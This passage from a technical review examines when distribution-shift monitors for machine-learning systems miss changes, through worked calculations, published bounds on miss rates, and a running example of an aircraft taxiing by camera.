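| A growing reference window and a sliding window | Any change within the initial period, followed by a constant mixture equal to its average |

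The second row could matter at an airport. Suppose a monitor compares the last 24 hours with a fixed reference month, in which one picture in 24 was foggy, at random times of day. Later, fog occurs only from 6 to 7 every morning. Any 24-hour window still contains one foggy hour, so the monitor is no more likely to alert than before, although the first flights of the day now always taxi in fog. Testing the monitor on an abrupt, lasting change would not expose this weakness, because such a change alters the average of every later window.

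Hinder and colleagues tested their theory on streams of 1,000 observations with sliding windows of 100, using a standard test for whether two samples differ. They ran each setting 500 times and recorded the smallest p-value from each run. A small p-value means the difference between two windows is unlikely to be due to chance. For the repeating stream, the smallest p-value was above 0.27 in about 90% of runs with two sliding windows, so no reasonable threshold would have produced an alert in those runs. A detector with a fixed reference of 100 observations did no better. With a reference of 150, the smallest p-value was close to zero in nearly every run.

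So the blind spot is narrow, and Hinder and colleagues say that the streams in it may be numerically unstable. It is also easy to shrink or avoid. Two detectors with different windows miss only the streams that both would miss, and detectors that look for any change within a single window don't have the problem.

An operator can use this insensitivity deliberately. In the same paper, the detector looked for leaks in a water network, where demand follows daily and weekly cycles. With one-day windows it picked up weekends, but with one-week windows it mainly picked up the leak. But the longer window would be just as insensitive to an established fault that recurs weekly, such as a valve left open every Saturday.

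### Rare, brief and repetitive evidence

In the remaining cases, the change reaches the monitor but leaves too little evidence. Suppose a new marking confuses the vision network at one runway exit, and 1% of taxi runs use that exit. The chance that none of the next 20 runs uses it is 0.99^20, or 82%, so the probability that a monitor detects the change within those runs can be at most 18 percentage points above its false-alarm rate.

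Waiting longer would hardly help Luo and colleagues' monitor. Even if every picture of the new marking were unmistakable, the network would correctly pick the newer picture only 50.5% of the time, below the 62% at which the score starts to grow. The monitor would have at most a 1.2% chance of ever alerting (own arithmetic). The plane could leave the runway every time it took that exit, and the overall failure rate would rise by only one percentage point.

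A separate score for each exit would solve this. With 100 equally busy exits, each score would start with a hundredth of the money and need 25 right guesses in a row. That would take about 2,500 taxi runs on average, because only one run in a hundred uses a given exit (own arithmetic). But the designer would have to know in advance that exits matter, and couldn't have learned this from the original tests, since nightfall affects every exit.

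Brief shifts are a similar problem. On the simulated evening, taxi runs are about 50 seconds apart. A dust cloud that lasts for six runs, or five minutes, can raise a fresh score to at most 9.8. Once the air clears, the guesses are fair bets again, so by Doob's inequality the chance that the score later reaches 100 is at most 9.8%. The monitor would miss at least 90% of such clouds, even with a perfect network (own arithmetic). In the original tests, the shift lasted for hundreds of steps if necessary, so evidence always had time to build up.

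A large number of observations can also give a false impression of how much evidence there is. If any two pictures from the same taxi run have a correlation of ρ in brightness, the average of n of them is as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent pictures. For a run of 30 pictures with a correlation of 0.9, that is 1.1. Suppose the average brightness falls by 0.3 standard deviations and the monitor sees 20 runs. With 600 independent pictures, a test for darkening with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect this almost every time. With the correlated pictures, its power is 41% (own arithmetic). A developer who tested on a collection of unrelated photographs, such as CIFAR-10, would see the first figure. Treating correlated pictures as independent in deployment would bring the power back up, but only by raising far too many false alarms.

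### Reference data that absorb the shift

Conformal martingales can miss a shift because they add each new observation to their reference pool, an effect that Liu and colleagues call test-time contamination.

Suppose the pool starts with 100 normal pictures, each new picture joins it, and every picture after the shift is stranger than all 100. The first shifted picture lands in the top 1% of ranks. The tenth is equally likely to land anywhere in the top 9%, the hundredth anywhere in the top half, and the nine-hundredth anywhere in the top 90% (own arithmetic). Each new picture is therefore weaker evidence of a shift than the one before. This may not matter for a sudden change, because the first few dozen pictures are enough to trigger an alert. In a slow change, the early pictures are only slightly strange, and by the time very strange ones arrive, the pool already contains many intermediate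 cases.

Shaer and colleagues (2026), whose method Liu and colleagues build on, keep the reference data fixed. Their monitor bets on whether new values rank higher or lower than the reference values on average. Since a limited reference sample gives slightly wrong ranks, the monitor subtracts a penalty from the result of each bet to cover the possible error. The penalty protects the false-alarm bound but makes the monitor miss some small shifts. With 1,000 reference values and a 1% allowance for an unrepresentative sample, the simplest version of the penalty cancels any gain from a shift that moves the average rank by less than about 5 percentage points, however long the shift lasts. For normally distributed values, that means a change in the mean of less than about 0.18 standard deviations (own arithmetic).

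A fixed reference is suitable if every shift should trigger an alert, but many operators want some shifts to pass. *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026) describes a monitor for robots that learn a model of their own movements and keep improving it. The monitor compares the model's prediction errors with a baseline that follows the robot's slow learning, so that only abrupt changes trigger an alert. This design suits that purpose, but a fault that develops slowly enough would also shift the baseline, so the monitor could miss it.

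### The cost of tolerating slow drift

*The Price of Self-Calibration* (Atarmla, 2026) calculates how much evidence a slow fault leaves in a monitor that adjusts its own threshold. The paper is a single-author preprint and covers only monitors that track a single number. Its experiments simulate the formula it analyses, so they check the algebra but don't test a deployed monitor. However, the central proofs are short and easy to verify.

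The monitor receives a score at each step and raises an alarm if the score is above the current threshold q. It then moves the threshold:

new q = q + η(e − α)

Here e is 1 after an alarm and 0 otherwise, α is the target alarm rate, and η controls how fast the threshold adapts. Alarms are routine in this design, and the operator looks for an unusual number of them. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, the values used in most of the simulations, an alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and a step without one lowers it by 0.005. The threshold stays level only if one step in ten triggers an alarm.

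Adding up all the movements over T steps gives

number of alarms − αT = (final q − initial q) / η

This equation holds for any data. If the threshold ends within 5 units of where it started after 10,000 steps, the number of alarms must be within 100 of the expected 1,000. That is an alarm rate between 9% and 11%, whether or not the system has broken down (own arithmetic). An on-target alarm rate follows from the update rule, so it is not evidence that the data are normal.

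Suppose a fault permanently raises every score by δ. The threshold eventually settles δ higher than it would have without the fault, and each extra alarm accounts for η of that increase. The fault therefore causes δ/η extra alarms in total, give or take one, however long it lasts. In the simulations, a step of one standard deviation caused exactly 20 extra alarms in each of 50 runs. The alarm rate then returns to 10% and no longer indicates the fault.

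If the scores instead rise by a small amount c at every step, the threshold has to rise at the same speed, which adds c/η to the alarm rate. For c = 0.0005 the alarm rate is 11% instead of 10%, and it stays at 11% no matter how far the scores have risen. The threshold can keep up until c reaches η(1 − α), or 0.045 here. Above that, even an alarm at every step can't raise the threshold fast enough, and the alarm rate goes to 100%.

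Atarmla compares a sudden step of 4 standard deviations with a slow ramp that reaches 8. The ramp causes 160 extra alarms and the step only 80 (own arithmetic), but the ramp's alarms are spread over a much longer time. The alarm rate in a moving window peaked at 26% after the step but never exceeded 14% during the ramp. A developer who tested only the step would see a clear burst of alarms and probably expect a fault twice as large to cause a bigger one.

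Checking for an excess of alarms is a simple way to solve part of this problem. Alarms in this design are more regular than independent events, because each one raises the threshold and makes the next less likely. Over windows of 800 steps, the alarm rate has a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points, compared with 1.06 for independent alarms. Atarmla tested two rules for detecting an excess, and neither raised a false flag in 40 runs. When ramps added 1.2 points to the alarm rate, the rule based on the correct figure of 0.4 detected all 40, and the rule that assumed independence detected none. An operator could also plot the threshold, which would climb by 8 standard deviations during the ramp.

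Neither solution is available if the operator must accept a slow climb as normal. Let D be a class of drifts that a monitor must tolerate, so that its false-alarm probability is at most α under every drift in D. Suppose a fault equals A − B, where A and B are drifts in D. If the fault and drift B happen together, their sum is A. The data then have the same distribution as under drift A without a fault, so the monitor alerts with probability at most α. This argument applies to every rule, including a test martingale, and to any amount of data.

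For example, an operator might tolerate changes in average brightness of up to 1 unit per week in either direction, because the seasons cause them. Suppose that in spring the days brighten by 1 unit per week while a failing sensor darkens the pictures by 2. The pictures then darken by 1 unit per week, as a healthy camera's would in autumn. After 20 weeks the sensor has lost 40 units, and no rule that allows the autumn darkening can reliably detect the loss.

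Atarmla concludes that every fault up to twice the tolerated speed is invisible, whatever its final size. This is a worst-case result, as the paper acknowledges, and "invisible" is a little too strong. If the season changed nothing, the same sensor would darken the pictures by 2 units per week, faster than any tolerated drift, and a good rule would eventually detect it. Without a seasonal change, only faults of up to 1 unit per week stay hidden, because they look like a tolerated drift.

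Faults slightly faster than the tolerated speed can be detected in principle, but detection can take a long time. Suppose the weekly readings have a standard deviation of 10 units, the season has no effect on them, and a fault darkens the pictures by 1.2 units per week. By the two-distribution bound, any rule with a 5% false-alarm rate has at most a 43% chance of detecting the fault after 20 readings (own arithmetic).

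The designer may never have chosen what speed of drift to tolerate. With η = 0.05, a drift of 0.001 standard deviations per step moves the alarm rate by 2 percentage points but adds up to 8 standard deviations in 8,000 steps (own arithmetic). If the operator treats every alarm rate between 8% and 12% as normal, η determines which drifts the monitor tolerates. A larger η makes the monitor tolerate faster drifts, while a smaller one leaves the threshold wrong for longer after every legitimate change.

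Luo and colleagues' monitor compares new pictures with a fixed set, so it doesn't absorb drift in this way. It still takes longer to detect slow changes, because its score falls while the network's advantage is small. If the network's accuracy rose steadily from 50% to 90% over 1,000 taxi runs, the score would typically fall for the first 300 runs and reach 100 only around run 640 (own arithmetic). At nightfall, by contrast, the network was almost always right from the start.

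### Systems that fail before the alert

An alert that is guaranteed to come eventually is useless if the system fails first. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) studied this problem in four simulated walking robots. A neural network learned to predict each robot's next sensor readings, and several monitors checked for unusually large prediction errors. After 300 normal steps, Hong altered the velocity readings by an error that grew by a fixed amount ε at each of the remaining 700 steps.

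For each robot and monitor, the detection rate rose from almost 0% to almost 100% within a narrow range of ε. For HalfCheetah, a running robot, the threshold was between 0.0003 and 0.004, depending on the monitor's settings. Atarmla attributes such thresholds to the same mechanism as in the self-adjusting monitor. That seems doubtful, because Hong's monitors compare the errors with a fixed baseline from before the fault. The slower faults may not have grown large enough to detect. At ε = 0.0003, the sensor error reaches only 0.21 by the end of the run (own arithmetic).

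The most worrying results concern Hopper, a robot that balances on one leg. At ε = 0.05, it fell after 25 steps on average, before any monitor raised an alert. The monitors needed roughly 50 steps of faulty data. Hong reports that much larger faults did trigger an alert before the fall, so the mid-sized faults are the dangerous ones. A developer who tested only severe faults would see the monitor alert in time in every test. Hopper is an extreme case, since it fell in about half the runs even with almost no fault, and two of the other three robots had no such dangerous range of faults.

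Hong also tested a sensor error that oscillated between −ε and ε. No monitor detected it in any robot, even at ε = 0.5. Hong argues that the positive and negative errors cancel, and calls such faults fundamentally invisible to monitors of this type. The experiment doesn't support such a broad claim, because one of the monitors uses individual prediction errors, which can't cancel each other. The comparison with steady drift is also uneven, because the drifting error reaches 700 times ε by the end of the run, while the oscillating one never exceeds ε. At ε = 0.01, the setting for which Hong compares the two signals in detail, the drifting error reaches 7 and the oscillating one at most 0.01 (own arithmetic). These monitors clearly miss small oscillating faults, but they might detect larger ones.

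### Shifts chosen by an adversary

An attacker can search for a monitor's blind spots, which accidental shifts fall into only by chance. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) uses the term adversarial drift for changes aimed at the deployed classifier. It points out that most detectors assume drift is unrelated to the classifier, and that an attacker can manipulate the detector too. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) injected malicious data into 12 benchmark streams and found that even a small number of attacks easily fooled the leading detectors of the time, though its own detector was more robust. Both papers predate most of the monitors discussed here, so the size of the effect may differ today.

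An average miss rate is a poor guide to how well a monitor will detect deliberate attacks. Suppose a monitor misses 1% of all kinds of shift. If accidental shifts are equally likely to be of any kind, it will miss 1% of them, but it will miss every shift made by an attacker who knows which kinds it misses and uses only those. Running several different monitors makes it harder to find a shift that all of them miss, but the best protection is probably to get correct labels for a random sample of cases. An attacker who raises the error rate from 2% to 12% can keep the inputs looking normal, but a random sample of 100 cases would then contain about 12 errors instead of 2 (own arithmetic).

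## When can a bound on misses be proved?

No useful bound on misses can hold for every shift, so a designer has to state which shifts or dangers the bound covers. Researchers have done this by collecting examples of past dangers, by counting only shifts that make the system perform worse, and by fixing in advance which feature has to change and by how much. Most of the proofs are short, but showing that their assumptions hold in deployment is harder.

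### Tuning the threshold on past dangers

In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo and colleagues use examples of dangerous situations. Their warning system for drivers uses a program that predicts where the surrounding cars will go. The system computes a safety score from this prediction, such as the distance to the nearest car, and warns the driver if the score is low. The predictions can be wrong, so a situation with a fairly high score may still end in a near-collision, and the designer must decide how high to set the warning threshold.

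Suppose the designer has records of 19 situations that turned out to be unsafe, each with its predicted score. They set the threshold at the highest of the 19 scores, so that the system would have warned in every case. If a twentieth unsafe situation is exchangeable with these 19, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 20. The system misses it only if its score is the highest of the 20, which has a probability of 1/20, or 5%.

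Luo and colleagues prove a slightly weaker bound of ε + 1/(N + 1), where N is the number of past unsafe cases and ε is the chosen setting. The second term allows for rounding. With 19 cases and ε = 5%, the theorem gives a bound of 10%, but 5% of 20 ranks is exactly one rank, so no rounding occurs and the true figure is 5% (own arithmetic).

The tests used two collections of recorded drives. The nuScenes collection has 952 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, and the Lyft collection has about 16,000 scenes of 25 seconds. Situations from the same scene resemble each other, so the tests used only one from each scene, picked at random. The calibration data contained 50 to 70 unsafe situations for nuScenes and about 50 for Lyft. The miss rate, averaged over 100 random splits of the data, always stayed within the proved bound. On nuScenes, the system gave unnecessary warnings in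 well under 1% of safe situations.

In another test, a neural network predicted whether a robot gripper would manage to pick up a synthetic object, and the system warned of likely failures. With ε at 5%, it missed 5% of the failures and gave false warnings for 11% of the successful grasps. With ε at 10%, it missed 10%, and the false warnings fell to 4%.

Luo and colleagues then replaced the network's predictions with random numbers. The miss rate stayed within the bound, but the system warned before 90% to 95% of the successful grasps. With a random network, the runway monitor instead keeps its bound on false alarms but misses nearly every shift.

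False warnings also become unavoidable when there are too few examples. With nine past cases, a threshold at the highest score misses 10% of dangers. To cut this to 5%, the system would have to warn half the time regardless of the score, so at least half of all safe situations would trigger a warning (own arithmetic). Luo and colleagues prove that, with N past cases and a target miss rate of ε, any system using only the ranks of the scores has a false-warning rate of at least 1 − (N + 1)ε.

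### One calibration set

The 5% in the example is an average over which 19 cases the designer happens to collect as well as over which danger comes next. In practice, the designer collects one set of cases and keeps the resulting threshold for a long time. The threshold's true miss rate is above x only if none of the 19 scores was in the top fraction x of all unsafe scores. For independent cases, this has probability (1 − x)^19:

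| True miss rate of the threshold | Probability with 19 past cases |
|---|---|
| Above 5% | 38% |
| Above 10% | 14% |
| Above 20% | 1.4% |

Half of calibration sets lead to a miss rate below 3.6%, but the sets with higher miss rates raise the average to 5%. (These figures are this report's own calculations.)

This 5% is consistent with the weaker bound of 14.6% for a fixed monitor after 19 tests without a miss, because the two percentages measure different things. The 5% is the chance that the system misses the next danger, calculated before anyone has collected the examples. The 14.6% is an upper bound on the long-run miss rate of a single threshold, with 95% confidence. It applies to the tuned threshold too, because only one calibration set in twenty leads to a higher miss rate. To be 95% confident that a single threshold misses at most 5% of dangers, the designer needs 59 examples, the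 same number as for a fixed monitor (own arithmetic).

For a 5% miss rate at 95% confidence, the stronger guarantee takes about three times as many examples as the weaker one if the threshold catches every past case. Luo and colleagues describe a much wider gap. They argue that the stronger guarantee requires a number of examples proportional to 1/ε², and their formula gives 599, about thirty times as many as the weaker guarantee takes (both ratios are own arithmetic). That is more examples than are needed when the threshold catches every past case.

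Which guarantee is better depends on who relies on it. Luo and colleagues point out that most drivers will have at most one collision, so an individual cares mainly about the next danger. But a manufacturer that calibrates one threshold on 19 cases and installs it in a million cars runs a 14% risk that the fleet will miss more than a tenth of all dangers.

The paper plays this risk down because the miss rate on the Lyft data had a variance of only 0.0019 across random splits at ε = 4%. But that is a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points (own arithmetic), which is larger than the 4% target. The miss rate was therefore hardly stable, although some of the variation comes from the small number of unsafe cases in each test set.

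A system can also meet a bound on its average miss rate while performing badly in some conditions. If 90% of dangers occur in dry weather and 10% in rain, a system that misses 1% of the dangers in dry weather can miss 41% of those in rain and still meet a 5% bound (own arithmetic). Luo and colleagues leave separate guarantees for such conditions to future work.

### When the danger is new

The bound still holds under one kind of distribution shift, a change in how common unsafe situations are, because the threshold depends only on the unsafe examples. For example, it holds for a driver who moves to a city with three times as many near-collisions, provided that they are the same kinds of near-collision.

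A new kind of danger breaks exchangeability. Suppose all 19 past cases involved cars, and then electric scooters appear, which the prediction program does not track. A near-collision with a scooter could get the same score as an empty road, and the system could miss every one. If it did, and scooters accounted for 10% of all dangers, the overall miss rate would rise from 5% to 14.5% (own arithmetic), and no one could detect the increase from the old examples.

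Luo and colleagues reply that an operator can collect new examples after a shift, because the method needs few of them. This is a fair point about the amount of data needed, but the operator first has to notice that a new kind of danger exists. The warning system can't help with that if it gives no warning in the new cases.

The same method could set the threshold of a shift monitor, with each shift counting as one case. The tests of the runway monitor covered 19 kinds of shift. A designer could run each one once, record the highest score reached before the deadline, and set the alert threshold to the lowest of these 19 values. The monitor would then miss the next shift at most 5% of the time if that shift were exchangeable with the 19, but researchers chose the 19 by hand, so there is no reason to assume this. The threshold would also determine the false-alarm bound through Doob's inequality.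 If the lowest value were 20, for example, that bound would be 5% instead of 1% (own arithmetic).

### Errors marked by a human

Some robots have no obvious safety score. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) ask a person to watch the robot, possibly in simulation, and stop any run that becomes unsafe. They store the robot's state at each stop. During deployment, the system raises an alert if the robot's state comes within a distance r of a stored state.

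Feldman and colleagues set r from the distances between the stored states, so they don't need to hold back examples for calibration. The same argument about ranks shows that, on average over sets of examples, the system fails to alert in at most a fraction ε of unsafe runs. They designed the method for very few examples, such as 25 unsafe runs. With labels from video, it could detect when a drone that steers by camera would fail to fly through a gate. They also used the stored states to make another drone controller more cautious, and report that this improved its safety in tests with 30 flights across six navigation tasks.

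The proof assumes that the robot's policy, its range of starting conditions, and the set of unsafe states all stay the same. If an alert switches the robot to a cautious backup mode, the bound does not cover errors in that mode, because they come from a different policy. It also doesn't cover dangers that the person failed to notice.

An alert still counts as a success if it comes only at the moment the person would have stopped the run. To make the guarantee require an earlier warning, the designer can label a state from several time steps before the failure, as Feldman and colleagues suggest.

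### Comparing costs with a proved limit

In *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021) measure how badly the robot performs its task and need no examples of danger. Each run has a cost between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a failed grasp and 0 for a successful one. They count only harmful shifts, meaning those that raise the expected cost.

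During training, they use a method from learning theory called PAC-Bayes to prove an upper and a lower limit on the expected cost under the training distribution. Each limit holds with probability 1 − δ. They then observe n independent runs in the new setting and allow for chance with a margin of

γ = √(ln(1/δ′) / (2n))

The verdict is "shifted" if the average observed cost exceeds the upper limit by more than γ, "not shifted" if the average is at least γ below the lower limit, and "unknown" otherwise. Under a harmful shift, the probability of a wrong "not shifted" verdict is at most δ + δ′. A bound of the same form holds for the probability of a wrong "shifted" verdict in a harmless setting.

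Farid and colleagues call the first result a bound on the false negative rate. It is weaker than a bound on misses as defined earlier, because a detector that returns "unknown" throughout a harmful shift makes no error under their definition. The theorem limits how often the detector returns "not shifted" when there is a harmful shift, but they describe the bounded quantity as the probability that a "not shifted" verdict is wrong. That probability can be much higher. If 90% of deployments have a harmful shift, and the detector returns "not shifted" in 5% of these and 10% of the others, the verdict is wrong 82% of the time (own arithmetic).

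The grasping test shows how often the detector can return "unknown" after a shift. The researchers trained a simulated robot arm on 500 mugs and reported an upper limit of 10% on its expected failure rate. With 10 test grasps and a total error allowance of 5%, the margin is 0.40, so the detector returns "shifted" only if at least six grasps fail. If a shift raised the failure rate from 10% to 30%, the detector would return "shifted" 5% of the time and "unknown" 95% of the time.

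With so few grasps, the detector could never output "not shifted", because that would require a negative average cost. Even if every grasp succeeded, it would need more than 160 to give that output. The bound on false negatives therefore holds automatically in this test, whatever the shift (own arithmetic).

The detector did well on larger changes. When bowls replaced the mugs, it reported a shift after four attempts in simulation and three on a real arm. The researchers also placed mugs over wider and wider areas. The real arm failed more often as the area grew, and the detector reported a shift at a range of 0.5 metres.

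In another experiment, a small drone flew through fields of obstacles, and its cost rose as it got closer to them. Farid and colleagues simulated 2,000 batches of ten flights at each level of difficulty. They saw no false verdicts in either direction, but many "unknown" verdicts when the cost was close to its training value. In one harmless variation, two standard detectors based on the network's outputs raised an alert in 100% and 98.6% of batches, while the cost-based methods did so in 0.1%.

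On the real drone, the method detected wind from a fan at its highest setting, about 5 metres per second. The drone's depth images did not show the wind, so a monitor of the images or the network's outputs could not have detected it. But when the researchers made the obstacle field harder by narrowing the gaps, ten flights were not enough for the method to declare a shift.

The same mathematics can bound misses if the designer specifies the smallest harm that matters. If a shift raises the arm's failure rate to at least 30%, 156 grasps are enough to guarantee a "shifted" verdict with 95% probability. But at 30%, the arm would fail about 47 times during those grasps (own calculation).

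The method's biggest drawback is that it has to observe the cost of each run, which measures how well the run went, and some runs usually have to go badly before the verdict changes. For the taxiing aircraft, the cost could be the greatest distance from the centre line. The vision network can't supply this figure because its estimates fail after dark, so the aircraft would need another instrument, such as precise satellite positioning. Farid and colleagues suggest using predicted costs in future work. The method would then not have to wait for runs to go badly, but its guarantee would need an assumption about the predictions.

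### Decisions that are no longer the best

A decision that performs worse than before does not always need to change, because it may still be the best available if every option has become worse. Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu (2026), in *Deciding When to Decide*, therefore compare the current decision with the best decision under new conditions. They assume the form of the objective is known and infer the decision maker's priorities from the original choice.

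One example is the police patrol zone plan that Atlanta used from December 2011 to March 2019. The monitor first raised an alert in June 2016, whereas a general test for changes in the data exceeded its threshold at every date.

Zheng and colleagues prove that, as the amount of data grows, the test's probability of detecting any loss that exceeds the tolerance by a fixed margin approaches 1, provided that the original choice reveals the priorities clearly enough. But this does not give a miss rate for a particular sample size. In an experiment on dividing shelf space between products, the test detected one harmful shift 14% of the time when the shift was small, 38% when it was moderate and 68% when it was large. They therefore describe the absence of an alert as inconclusive.

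### A stated change in a stated feature

Kuang and Xia prove a bound that requires neither past dangers nor costs, but it covers only shifts in a feature chosen beforehand. Each new observation has a position u between 0 and 1 in the reference distribution, where 0.9 means the observation is larger than 90% of reference values. A function h(u) assigns each position a payoff that averages zero when there is no shift. Its average under the shift is called the contrast, Δ.

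For the payoff h(u) = u − 1/2, the contrast is the probability that a new value is larger than a random reference value, minus one half. A contrast of 0.1 means the new value is larger 60% of the time. For normally distributed data, this is a rise in the mean of about 0.36 standard deviations (own arithmetic).

Let α be the limit on the false-alarm probability and β the acceptable miss rate. The theorem uses the quantity

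r = (1/Δ²) × ln(e / (αβ|Δ|))

The guarantee is that, for some constant C, the monitor alerts within about C × r observations with probability at least 1 − β. The observations must be independent, the shift must be present from the start, and there must be at least C × r reference values. A miss here means that the monitor has not alerted by that deadline, so the probability of a miss is at most β for every shift with that contrast or a larger one.

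Small contrasts require far more data. With α and β both at 1%:

| Contrast | 1/Δ² | Logarithm | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 12.51 | 1,251 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 14.82 | 148,155 |

Reducing the contrast from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore raises both the required number of observations and the required size of the reference sample about 118-fold (own arithmetic). The square of the contrast accounts for a factor of 100, and the logarithm for the rest.

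The theorem does not specify C, and the constants in the proof are very large. For a contrast of 0.1, the explicit version in the appendix requires about 940,000 observations and at least as many reference values. A well-chosen fixed bet would typically trigger an alert after about 80 observations (own arithmetic). The theorem is therefore more useful for comparing how hard different shifts are to detect than for setting a deadline.

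A simpler test has a much better proved bound if the designer knows the reference distribution. The monitor waits for n observations, averages their payoffs and alerts if the average is above Δ/2. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent, bounded values is likely to be from its expected value. Here it implies that the false-alarm probability and the miss rate are both at most

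e^(−nΔ²/2)

For a contrast of 0.1, 922 observations are enough to bring the probabilities of a miss and a false alarm each below 1% (own arithmetic). But this monitor checks only once, at the deadline, so it can't warn early of a large shift.

This test could give the taxiing aircraft a usable guarantee. The aircraft starts to fail consistently about 96 runs after 5pm. With 96 observations, both error bounds are 1% at a contrast of 0.31. A brightness monitor would therefore miss at most 1% of evenings on which a new picture has, on average over those runs, at least an 81% chance of being darker than a random daytime picture (own arithmetic). The guarantee assumes that brightness varies independently from run to run, which would be wrong if the same clouds stayed over the airport for an hour. It also covers only darkening, so it would not apply if the camera tilted.

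### Zero contrast and limited reference data

A large shift can have zero contrast. In the earlier example, where the numbers only become more spread out, the payoff u − 1/2 has zero contrast. The payoff |2u − 1| − 1/2, which is higher for values at both extremes, has a contrast of about 0.126 (own arithmetic). Splitting the starting money between the two payoffs extends the guarantee to both kinds of change, but not to shifts with zero contrast under both.

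More time can't fully compensate for a small reference sample either. An endless stream of new observations would reveal the new distribution exactly, but the monitor would still know the old one only from its n reference values. Kuang and Xia derive a limit on power from this. It applies to every monitor whose false-alarm bound holds for all distributions. If the mean of normal data with a standard deviation of 1 changes by μ, the power is at most

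Φ(μ√n − z)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and z is 2.33 for a false-alarm bound of 1%. The runway monitor had 639 reference pictures. If the only change were a rise in normally distributed brightness of 0.1 standard deviations, no such monitor could have power above 58%, even with unlimited time (own arithmetic).

### Bounding harm without labels

Another way to restrict the problem is to assume that the correct labelling rule belongs to a known family and does not change. Suppose a machine part fails above some unknown temperature. In the training data, every part at 70 degrees or below worked, and every part at 74 degrees or above failed. A classifier that predicts failure above 72 degrees fits these data, but so does one with any other cut-off between 70 and 74.

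On a new batch without labels, the classifier can be wrong only about parts between 70 and 74 degrees. If 1% of the batch is in that range, the classifier's error rate on the batch is at most 1%, however much the other temperatures have changed. If 30% is in that range, different cut-offs that fit the training data could classify many of those parts differently, so the classifier may be unreliable.

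*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to neural networks. Its method, D3M, samples alternative classifiers that should fit the training data about as well as the deployed one. It then measures the largest share of new inputs on which any one of them disagrees with the deployed classifier. D3M raises an alert if this share is unusually high compared with the shares for batches from the reference period.

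The theory covers an idealised, two-class version of D3M that compares the deployed classifier with every alternative in the family that has a low error rate on the training distribution. If the family contains the true labelling rule, that rule is one of the alternatives, so a shift that raises the deployed classifier's error rate also raises its disagreement with that rule. However, D3M uses only the largest disagreement, which may not rise if another alternative already disagreed just as much before the shift.

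The paper's inequalities guarantee an increase in the largest disagreement only if the error rate rises by more than twice the error allowed on the training distribution. If that allowance is 10%, the error rate might rise from 10% to 30% without increasing the largest disagreement, even with unlimited data (own arithmetic).

Nguyen and colleagues also try to show that a large enough increase in disagreement implies harm. They assume that the total variation distance between the old and new inputs is at most κ, and require the disagreement to increase by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is a small training error. But the rate at which two classifiers disagree is the probability of an event, so it can't change by more than κ. Unless κ and ε are both zero, no shift can meet the condition. This leaves a gap in the argument that D3M ignores harmless shifts, although it doesn't affect the argument about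 misses.

The practical version samples alternatives by varying only the network's last layer, and may not find the one that disagrees most. The researchers tested it on three datasets where accuracy was known to fall, with the false-alarm rate set at 10%:

| Dataset | Alerts with 10 inputs | Alerts with 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, different hospitals | 38% | 69% |
| CIFAR-10.1, newly collected photographs | 40% | 74% |
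| Camelyon17, tissue images from different hospitals | 89% | 99% |

The 69% for heart disease had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten runs, so the miss rate of any one trained monitor could be much higher or lower. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that larger batches may be necessary. Larger batches would not help if the labelling rule changed, as when the clinic moved its threshold for hypertension, because the method's assumption would then be false.

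In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) study a learner that receives labelled training examples and unlabelled new inputs, and runs a test on them. Whenever the test accepts, they require the classifier to have a low error rate on the new distribution, with high probability. They also require the test to accept with high probability if the distribution of inputs has not changed, which rules out a test that rejects everything.

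For the machine parts, the test could accept the new data if none of 299 randomly drawn new parts is between 70 and 74 degrees. This would support an error rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence (own arithmetic). The test may reject some harmless shifts because it accepts data only when it can certify a low error rate.

Klivans and colleagues give efficient methods for fairly simple classifiers, including decision trees and half-spaces, which divide the inputs with a flat boundary. These methods assume that the training inputs follow a particular distribution, such as a Gaussian. Runway pictures do not, and the vision network is far more complex than a half-space, so the methods provide no certificate for the taxiing aircraft.

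| Method | Main assumptions | Guarantee | What remains unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold from past dangers, Luo and colleagues | The next unsafe case is exchangeable with past ones | Miss rate of at most ε + 1/(N + 1), averaged over calibration sets | New kinds of danger, and fleets that share one unlucky threshold |
| Distance from past errors, Feldman and colleagues | Same policy, starting conditions and unsafe states | Miss rate of at most ε, averaged over sets of examples | Dangers the human overlooked, and errors under a new policy |
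| Observed cost, Farid and colleagues | Independent runs with measurable costs | A harmful shift leads to "not shifted" with probability at most δ + δ′ | Harmful shifts that stay "unknown", and failures before the verdict |
| Loss compared with the best decision, Zheng and colleagues | Known form of the objective, and priorities that the original choice reveals | Detection becomes certain as the data grow | Misses at any particular sample size |
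| Payoffs based on rank, Kuang and Xia | Independent data, enough reference values and a minimum contrast | An alert within about C × r observations with probability at least 1 − β | Shifts with little or no contrast in the chosen feature |
| Disagreement between classifiers, Nguyen and colleagues | An unchanged labelling rule within a known family | In the ideal version, disagreement rises if the added error is large enough | Changed labelling rules, smaller harms, and misses by the practical version |
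| Testable learning, Klivans and colleagues | A simple family of labelling rules and a suitable training distribution | Low error whenever the test accepts, with high probability | Changed labelling rules, and systems too complex for the known methods |

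## How do monitors fare on shifts outside their original tests?

Every proved bound on a monitor's misses excludes some shifts, and experiments are the only evidence of how the monitor handles them. The most informative experiments use shifts that were not used to design the monitor.

In *Failing Loudly*, an early study, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2019) compared methods for detecting distribution shift. They altered images and label frequencies, and varied the strength of the change, the share of inputs affected and the sample size. The best method overall applied standard two-sample tests to the outputs of a pretrained classifier. In *Does Your Model Know the Digit 6 Is Not a Cat?*, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) studied detectors that judge one input at a time. They tuned each detector on one set of outliers and tested it on another. The existing detectors had low accuracy on realistic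 images, and the researchers argued that tests with a single set of outliers had overstated their performance.

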